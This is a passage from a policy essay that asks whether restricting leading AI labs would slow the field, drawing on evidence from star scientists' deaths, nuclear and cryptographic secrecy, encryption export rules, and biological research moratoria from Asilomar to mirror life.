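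After a star died, the star's former co-authors published 21% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The subfield as a whole grew by about 5%, though this estimate is less certain. The additional papers from people who had never worked with the star were unusually good, judging by their later citations. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), an earlier study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, also found that co-authors became less productive after a star died, especially if they had worked on similar subjects.

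| Citation rank among all papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions, but they drew on newer ideas and mostly cited research from outside the subfield. The stars could rarely have kept them out directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such a dominant figure. Publications by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the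 most-cited stars died but by only 4% after the others died. Fewer outsiders also seem to have come in where the star's circle was close-knit or had influence over funding, but these differences are mostly not statistically significant.

In an earlier draft, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but in the published version they call the overall effect on society ambiguous. This is partly because the newcomers wrote fewer papers on other subjects, so their total output didn't rise. The 
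counts also leave out the star's own papers, so a subfield could grow by this measure while losing its most important contributor, and for AI the loss of the leaders' own work is a large part of what matters.

### Who loses and who moves in

The findings on wartime science and on the deaths of star scientists conflict less than they seem to. After a star died, newcomers could still draw on the latest work from the rest of science, and they did well largely because they brought in ideas from elsewhere. Wartime scientists lost access to some of that work. Restricting a single AI lab would probably resemble the death of a star, since other labs with plenty of compute could take over its work and use everyone else's latest results. Restricting all the frontier labs would be more like the war.

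The outcome also depends on how many people rely on the leaders. Co-authors wrote only about 11% of the papers in the stars' subfields, so a 21% drop in their output lowers the total by about 2%, while an 8.6% rise in everyone else's output raises it by almost 8%. With the same percentage changes, a subfield would break even if co-authors wrote 29% of the papers and shrink if they wrote more. In AI, many followers train on the frontier labs' outputs or build on their methods, so the share of work that depends on the leaders could easily exceed 29%.

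Iaria and colleagues cite other studies of leading scientists, with mixed results. In several, the scientists made their co-authors more productive, but in others they had no effect on colleagues in the same department. One study even found that they harmed other researchers when the number of jobs and the space in journals were fixed. Chips are similarly limited in AI, so if restricted labs bought fewer, followers could buy more unless export controls prevented it.

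Compute also limits who could take the leaders' place. Azoulay and colleagues warn that insiders may be more likely to take over in fields that need expensive equipment. The closest comparison in their data is subfields with many large clinical trials, which showed effects of about the same size, but the estimates are imprecise. A biologist may be able to move into a neighbouring subject with a modest grant, whereas few organisations have enough chips to train a frontier model. The most likely newcomers to frontier AI are therefore large companies that already own chips or can rent them, and a rule that applied only to today's frontier labs would leave those companies free to replace them.

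Azoulay and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to industrial research, where markets have more influence over what people work on. A company that sees its main rivals held back has a stronger commercial reason to step in than most academics have. But a restricted lab, unlike a dead scientist, keeps its staff, chips and customers and may return at full speed. Investors would probably hesitate to pay for a replacement if they expected the restriction to end within a year. In the star study, newcomers arrived gradually, and their number was still growing five years after a death. A short restriction might therefore end before many new competitors had appeared, while a long or open-ended one would give them time to establish themselves.

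## Secrecy and export control in nuclear physics and cryptography

In nuclear physics and cryptography, scientists and governments tried to keep discoveries secret after much of the underlying science had spread. Secrecy about nuclear bomb design slowed other countries much less than the shortage of material to build one. Cryptography, the science of codes, requires no comparably scarce material. Outsiders independently rediscovered its best-documented secrets, some within a few years and one after about 16 years.

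### Szilard's campaign

In December 1938, researchers in Germany found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had feared this possibility for years and wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject.

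Few physicists liked Leo Szilard's proposal to keep fission research secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). In February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published the finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Only Columbia was running a similar experiment, and it got the same result at almost the same time.

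Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, which would show whether a chain reaction was realistic. At the end of March, Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and the American groups Szilard approached supported the plan.

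Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. His group might also lose funding for work on nuclear power if others published first, and a news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the main result. On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

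The plan needed the agreement of only a few laboratories, but it failed because one refused. Even if Joliot had agreed, it might not have gained much time. Weart lists the discoveries that physicists made but did not publish over the following months. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a nuclear reactor would run if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons.

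### What the later censorship hid

Publication continued freely for about another year, according to the official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945). Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing when war broke out in September 1939, but the United States was still neutral.

In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it was suitable for use in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side. Later that year, German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it.

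Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but Germany decided around October 1941 not to attempt a full-scale bomb project, and a working reactor would have been only the first step towards a bomb. Still, this is probably the best case for secrecy in this history. The withheld figure mattered because it concerned the route to plutonium, a bomb material, and because the American paper would have corrected a German error.

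In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a step toward making plutonium without realising its importance for bombs. Other scientists protested, including some in Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication in the field, without any government order. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that authors would still get credit. Many appeared after the war, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

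In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one (Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*). Frontier labs that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject could alert their rivals in the same way.

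In February 1941, before Flerov's warning, V.A. Maslov wrote to the Soviet defence commissar urging him to organise military work on atomic energy, citing research mostly published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Soviet spies learned of the Western work that September. The missing papers probably strengthened a case that others had already made.

### Designing a bomb and building one

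After World War II, the American government kept bomb designs secret. In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much protection this secrecy gave. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public sources. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous weapons designers calculated what would have happened.

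They finished in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A Livermore designer later told them that their bomb would have made an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima. One of the three said their big advantage over the original inventors was knowing that a bomb could work.

This is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep a competent group from a plausible design for long. But the physicists never had to obtain the material or build anything, and experts answered their test requests, whereas a real country would have had to learn from its own experiments.

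In 1979, the US Department of Energy went to court to keep an article about the hydrogen bomb out of *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, and eventually failed. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced together guesses about how such bombs worked. MacKenzie points out in *Knowing Machines* that the lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses. It also encouraged others to look for information about the bomb. A student working for a civil liberties group found a detailed secret report that had ended up by mistake on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs.

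MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as published physics. If every experienced designer died without training a successor, later designers would have to reinvent much of the craft. Their evidence includes the early plans for Los Alamos, which provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, because the physicists understood the theory well but badly underestimated the engineering.

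*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi) describes countries that took longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. The best-known example is the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, but their scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

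### Secrets, skill and scarce material

We can't tell from the Soviet case how much of the delay came from missing skill, because the country also had to build an industry to produce plutonium after a devastating war. Two other cases make the causes easier to separate. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), describes the early years of Livermore, which the United States founded in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory. Its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and the country already had bomb material. Their first two tests still failed, but they had chosen unfamiliar designs, and a cautious copy of an existing design might have worked.

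China reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its scientists still had to learn how to build a bomb. If the news reports behind this account are right, a lack of skill can be a serious obstacle even for a country that has the plans and the material.

A shortage of bomb material has been the more general obstacle. Even the Americans, after an enormous industrial effort, could not have had a second uranium bomb before January 1946. Iraq bought a lot of equipment but had not worked out how to produce bomb material when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it.

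Skill may protect AI leaders for less time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to make PCR work, but now they can buy a machine. Much of the skill of training AI models could likewise end up in software that anyone can download. AI developers can also run many small experiments without attracting attention, whereas a nuclear test is expensive and conspicuous. However, small experiments can mislead developers about what works in large models, so followers would still have to spend heavily to gain some of their experience.

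### Codes that people invented twice

Cryptography gives a cleaner measure of independent discovery, because secret and open researchers sometimes invented the same thing and the dates are known.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Distributing these keys was difficult for armed forces. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in a secret report that strangers can communicate securely without first sharing a key if the recipient takes part in the encryption. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the idea came to him in bed one night and that the proof took only a few minutes.

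A practical method took almost four years. In November 1973, Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks described one that relies on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a large number. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later found a way for two people to agree on a key while others listen. Both know a small number x and a large number q. One person picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks b and sends xᵇ. They do all their arithmetic modulo q, which means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, and both get the same key:

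(xᵇ)ᵃ = (xᵃ)ᵇ (mod q).

An eavesdropper sees xᵃ and xᵇ, but if q is large enough, working out a or b would take far too long.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford knew nothing of this when they proposed public-key cryptography in 1976. That November they published the same key exchange as Williamson's. In April 1977, three MIT researchers described RSA, a system very similar to Cocks's and now known by their initials. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts that GCHQ made the discovery in parallel.

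Another secret lasted much longer. In the early 1970s, IBM developed a cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Its designers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to break ciphers, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has two messages m and m′ encrypted with the same unknown key k and compares the results. Many ciphers mix in the key with the operation ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The key then cancels out:

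(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′.

The attacker can therefore follow the difference between the messages through part of the cipher without knowing the key. With enough pairs, patterns in these differences reveal the key. IBM designed DES to resist this method, which needs about 10¹⁴ messages of the attacker's choosing to break it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, IBM kept its reasoning secret. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the company feared the method would help other countries. Researchers working openly published the method in 1990.

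| Discovery | Secret date | Open date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical system based on prime factors | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | written up in August 1976, invented earlier | November 1976 | at least 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years |

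GCHQ's lead shrank by three years between the first discovery and the second. The agency took 46 months to get from the idea to a practical system. Open researchers took ten, without help from GCHQ or knowledge that it was ahead. In the terms used earlier for AI, the open researchers' follower speed was well above 1.

We should not expect AI followers to move that fast, because few people at GCHQ seem to have worked on the problem and it needed hardly any equipment. But the case shows that a leader can be ahead simply because it started earlier. Open researchers also found a family of public-key systems that GCHQ had missed, based on a different mathematical puzzle, although these systems turned out to be weak.

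Differential cryptanalysis may have stayed secret longer than public-key methods because fewer people had a reason to look for it. Public-key methods solved a problem that the spread of computers was making urgent. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the open version of differential cryptanalysis, write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that a newer cipher called FEAL prompted their work. DES had been public since 1977, but IBM had already protected it against the attack.

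Outsiders in these cases did not know there was anything to find, whereas DeepSeek had OpenAI's announcement to guide it and came close to o1 on some tests within four months. The cryptography gaps are therefore a better guide to what happens when a lab hides a discovery completely. They probably overstate how long such a discovery would stay secret in AI, where far more people are looking. In 1982, open cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. But the table is also biased toward short gaps, because it can't include secrets that nobody has rediscovered or revealed.

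### The NSA and the academics

The NSA regarded the Diffie–Hellman technique as classified even though its inventors had used no secret material. In July 1977, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work and warned that such papers might break arms export laws. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself at a conference that October, because the university could defend a professor more easily. *Keeping Secrets* (Stanford Magazine, 2014) reports that the conference went ahead without trouble. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

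The ideas were already spreading. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. The government put secrecy orders on two private inventions, one by a professor in Wisconsin and one by three engineers in Seattle, but lifted both in 1978 after protests. Inman then sought a law to control cryptographic research, but the bill was "dead on arrival", according to an internal NSA history.

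The NSA also reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation. It approved the one that paid for RSA because the wording was too general for reviewers to foresee the result. Anyone screening AI research in advance would face the same difficulty.

A voluntary scheme remained. From the early 1980s, researchers could send papers to the NSA for comment when they submitted them to a journal, and were free to ignore its advice. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and that both disputes ended amicably. The scheme collapsed after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied so much.

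Wallerstein left open whether the scheme would work in other fields, but pointed out that cryptography was unusual. It was a tiny field in which most researchers were colleagues, problem papers were rare and one expert agency could judge them. AI has none of these advantages. The scheme also did not slow the field as a whole, because most papers were published unchanged.

### Export rules and PGP

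The government had more success limiting the use of cryptography. Until 1996, American law treated most encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and producing a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive. Diffie and Landau argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the rules therefore weakened encryption in the United States too.

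A cipher's strength depends on the length of its key, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992, the government agreed to speed up export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month. Trying every 56-bit key, the length used in DES, would have taken it more than 5,000 years, although specialised machines could do it much faster. The NSA had earlier wanted DES to use 48-bit keys instead of IBM's original 64, and the two sides settled on 56.

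Export rules worked less well against free software. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, combined published methods into an email program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which used keys far longer than the rules allowed. A grand jury investigated for more than a year and dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, in a typeface computers could easily read, and the government did not object.

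Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules by suing for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges held that the rules violated his freedom of speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court reached a new decision. The new rules took effect in January 2000 after years of lobbying by the computer industry, which saw them as a victory.

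By then, strong public-key methods had been in the open literature for more than 20 years, yet people still encrypted only a tiny fraction of the world's communications. Diffie and Landau attribute this partly to export rules and partly to technical difficulty and weak demand. Inman remembers weak demand as the main reason the NSA's worst fears did not come true. The rules probably delayed widespread encryption by some years, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the other causes.

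The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule on who may sell or use a powerful model. Such a rule could delay wide access through commercial products, but it would not keep researchers from building a better model. It would also do little about weights that people had already downloaded, which are as easy to copy as PGP.

### Which case AI resembles

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Frontier AI |
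|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few laboratories in 1939, nine countries with weapons today | A few dozen open researchers in 1982, later anyone with a computer | Perhaps a few dozen organisations with enough chips, many more that know the methods |
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Chips |
| Detectability | Fairly high | Very low | High for large training runs, low for small ones |
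| Commercial demand | Little for weapons, some for power | Weak at first, strong by the 1990s | Very strong |

AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to cryptography in having a physical bottleneck and being easy to detect, at least for the largest models. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that American intelligence could follow even South Africa's small secret bomb programme in reasonable detail. Large computing clusters are also hard to hide. This favours rules that limit or track chips over rules that try to keep methods secret.

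AI is closer to cryptography than to nuclear physics in its commercial demand and the spread of its methods. Companies that lost foreign sales helped end the encryption rules, and American chip makers have a similar reason to oppose export controls. Customers also already want better AI, whereas the public had little interest in encryption for years, which helped the NSA.

The leaders did not slow down in either case. The United States kept building bombs while it guarded its secrets, and the NSA kept working on codes. GCHQ comes closest to a leader that slowed down, because it released nothing for outsiders to build on. Outsiders still caught up on public-key methods, but they needed only pencil, paper and ordinary computers. Followers in AI would need chips to match today's frontier, and many more to go beyond it.

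No theory lets a bomb-maker do without plutonium or enriched uranium, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP currently takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, then in roughly five to seven years a group with eight H100s could train an equally capable model in 100 days. Until then, control over chips could still limit who trains such a model, but afterwards governments would find it about as hard to contain as PGP.

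## Research moratoria in the life sciences

In 1939, the physicists' plan to keep fission research secret failed because of one refusal. Biologists had more success in 1974, when researchers around the world stopped certain experiments at the request of eleven American scientists. Since then, scientists, funders and governments have held back several other kinds of biological research.

| Restriction | Whom it bound | How long it lasted | What stopped | What went on | What ended it |
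|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Researchers everywhere, by request only | July 1974 to February 1975 | Two types of experiment | Other gene splicing, and a patent application | A vote at the Asilomar conference |
| US rules on recombinant DNA | Laboratories with federal funding | Strict from 1975 to 1978, mostly gone by 1982 | The riskiest experiments, and others outside secure laboratories | Company research | Evidence that the dangers were small |
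| H5N1 pause | 39 flu researchers who signed a statement | January 2012 to January 2013 | Work on making H5N1 spread more easily | Other flu research | The researchers themselves, once some governments had set conditions |
| US funding pause | Laboratories with federal funding | October 2014 to December 2017 | 21 projects at first, 10 of which later got exemptions | Work with other funding | A new review procedure |
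| US order on gain-of-function research | Laboratories with federal funding | May 2025 to July 2026 | Work that could make pathogens more dangerous | Work with other funding | A new policy that bans federal funding |
| Norm against heritable genome editing | Doctors and researchers, by law in most countries | Since about 2015, with no end date | Pregnancies from edited embryos, with one known breach | Laboratory work on embryos, some of it with private money | Still in force |
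| Call not to create mirror life | Nobody formally | Since December 2024 | Plans to build mirror bacteria | Work on mirror-image molecules | Still in force |

### A leading laboratory that held back alone

Paul Berg's group at Stanford was among the first to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. In 1971 Berg's student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. A cancer researcher warned that the altered bacterium might infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

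The rest of the field kept going. Mertz herself helped find a much simpler way of joining DNA. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and used this method to copy frog genes in the same bacterium. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, calls this an experiment Mertz could not perform because of the safety concerns. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Morrow went behind Berg's back.

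The decision by Berg's group to give up an experiment is the closest of these cases to a restriction on the leaders alone, and it hardly slowed the field. But the group gave up only that one experiment and kept publishing work that helped everyone else.

### The pause of 1974

Once the method became simple, scientists kept calling Berg to ask for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter urging scientists everywhere not to start experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, or experiments that used genes from animal viruses. They asked only for careful thought before experiments that put animal genes into bacteria.

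*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) says that scientists universally observed the request to pause, although nobody could enforce it. Berg and Singer helped to organise the pause, so they are not neutral, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written with AI risk in mind, reaches the same conclusion.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and voted to resume work under safety rules. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that only four or five people voted against the final statement. They included Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. Full guidelines followed in the summer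 of 1976. They prohibited some experiments and allowed others only in laboratories with suitable containment. The NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, so the rules restricted research for much longer than the pause did.

Scientists had several reasons to comply besides conscience. Lawyers at Asilomar had frightened them by warning of personal liability. The historian Matthew Cobb writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that they accepted rules of their own because they feared harsher ones from the government. Money probably mattered most. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out that the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support.

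Promises alone were less reliable than the threat of losing funding. In the early 1970s an NIH virologist, Andrew Lewis, wanted to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who agreed in writing to take precautions. The NIH adopted the idea, and Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers broke the agreement. The NIH could use funding to penalise even work done abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised gene treatment on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. The NIH penalised him through his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years.

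### The race for insulin

The NIH's rules did not bind companies that used their own money, and investors soon saw that bacteria with human genes might produce valuable drugs. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Matthew Cobb thinks that if the application had become known before or during Asilomar, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976.

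Three groups then raced to produce insulin, and Yi describes how each dealt with the rules:

- **UCSF.** In early 1977, researchers used a carrier for the insulin gene that the NIH had not yet certified. They discovered the breach on 4 February but went on studying the results for weeks before eventually destroying the material. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".
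- **Harvard and Biogen.** The city of Cambridge, where Harvard is, imposed its own three-month moratorium in 1976 and later turned the NIH's rules into local law. Walter Gilbert's team took its work to a high-security laboratory in Britain.
- **Genentech.** The company had chemists build an artificial insulin gene. The rules were about natural DNA from animals and viruses, so this got around them. Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in September 1978, before the NIH relaxed anything.

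So within about two years of the guidelines, competition for one profitable product had led to a breach, a move abroad and a workaround. The workaround didn't compromise safety, because an artificial gene could not carry the unknown viral fragments that had worried people at Asilomar. The rules changed how Genentech reached its goal but probably didn't delay it much. An AI rule that covers only one way of building a capability, such as very large training runs, could likewise lead labs to use another method without delaying them much.

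### Whether Asilomar delayed anything that mattered

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, gives the clearest estimate. He writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together probably set research back by two or three years at most. The restrictions ran from 1974 to about 1982, so even a three-year setback means that the field advanced at roughly 60% of its normal pace. But this is an insider's impression, and Walters does not explain how he arrived at it.

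Others disagree about whether the delay was worthwhile. Watson soon called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, complains that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments, which made it harder to find out how large the risks were. According to the National Library of Medicine, however, the pause slowed progress only briefly, and common rules helped research afterwards. Berg and Singer also think scientists benefited, because their openness helped prevent restrictive national laws. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and none became law.

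Historians have mostly asked what else Asilomar changed. Yi argues that without it, someone other than Genentech might have won the insulin race. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that Asilomar's rules matter less than its example of scientists governing themselves.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different research. For insulin the delay was probably short. Berg and Singer recall that useful products took longer than expected because the experiments were harder than people had thought, and they would have been hard without any rules. Scientists who wanted to study tumour viruses or the genes of higher organisms probably lost more time, since the rules were strictest for them and few laboratories were secure enough. Nobody seems to have compared the restricted lines of research with unrestricted ones, as economists have done for wartime science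 and secret patents, so the size of the delay is a matter of opinion.

### Bird flu and the power of funders

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals through the air. After the teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, but it lasted a year.

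The attempt to withhold the details failed sooner. Nobody had found a practical way to share them only with the people who needed them. In March the board accepted revised versions of both papers, though it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's, and by June both journals had published them. The attempt delayed the details by months, and they could not be withdrawn after publication.

Funders have held this field back for longer. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause ended after three years, when the health department introduced a pre-funding review for risky projects.

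According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a stricter review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to have a replacement policy ready within 120 days. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) described this as a pause until the new policy was in place. The White House missed the deadline, which disappointed the critics of the research whom Reason (2025) interviewed. It did not release the policy until July 2026.

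By then the pause had been in place for almost 15 months, and the policy made it lasting. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research. Galen Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that it also restricts some research abroad, and that projects are judged by their possible consequences instead of by a short list of pathogens.

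Governments can stop this kind of research by withholding money because the research has, as Matthew Cobb puts it, "no commercial implications". They have less power over work that somebody else will pay for. A funding ban cannot reach gain-of-function research done without federal funding, and Trump's order also called for a strategy to limit that research, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. In medical research generally, industry overtook the US government as a funder between 1986 and 1995. Government spending rose from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry spending rose from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion, according to figures in Walters' foreword.

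### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. The norm against it is older than the tools that made it practical. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that many scientists thought nobody should consider it without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. An international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to go ahead before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Later summits also opposed it, most recently in 2023. Matthew Cobb notes that it is illegal in most countries.

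In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The Chinese government charged him with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. The norm did not stop everyone, since He Jiankui broke it within three years, but it has worked well at delaying wider use. Eight years after his announcement, no clinic openly offers the procedure, and no other scientist seems to have publicly followed his example.

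Research on editing human embryos continues, short of starting a pregnancy. In 2026 scientists at Columbia University reported editing human embryos in the laboratory but called clinical use premature, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Undark (2026) names three American start-ups that aim to edit embryos, one of which, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March. Another, Preventive, has raised about $30 million, according to the news summary site Particle News. Preventive says it is not preparing a pregnancy, and federal law prevents the American drug regulator from considering trials.

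These are small sums, and most of the gene-therapy industry opposes heritable editing. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeats a call by three organisations, including the industry's own Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, for a ten-year moratorium. Companies that treat existing patients would gain little from edited babies and could suffer from a scandal. Demand may also be limited. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, list a lack of medical need among their reasons for waiting at least ten years. The start-ups will test whether the norm can survive if a real market develops.

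### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things occur naturally in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned against creating one (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024). Two of them estimate in Think Global Health that such an organism could be possible in 10 to 30 years.

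The call has no legal force, but some of the people best placed to do the work have joined it. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they include recipients of a $3 million government grant from 2019 to design and build mirror cells. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories believe nobody is actively trying to create mirror bacteria.

That is impressive, but it has required little sacrifice so far. Nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in these two years anyway, and scientists can still work on the field's most promising use, drugs made from mirror-image molecules. That permitted work also makes a mirror bacterium easier to build. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing, and that further progress could increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it, according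 to BBC Science Focus.

The voluntary call may therefore help most by giving governments time to act. The Carnegie Endowment proposes starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, as a step towards stronger government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties in parallel, because these take a long time.

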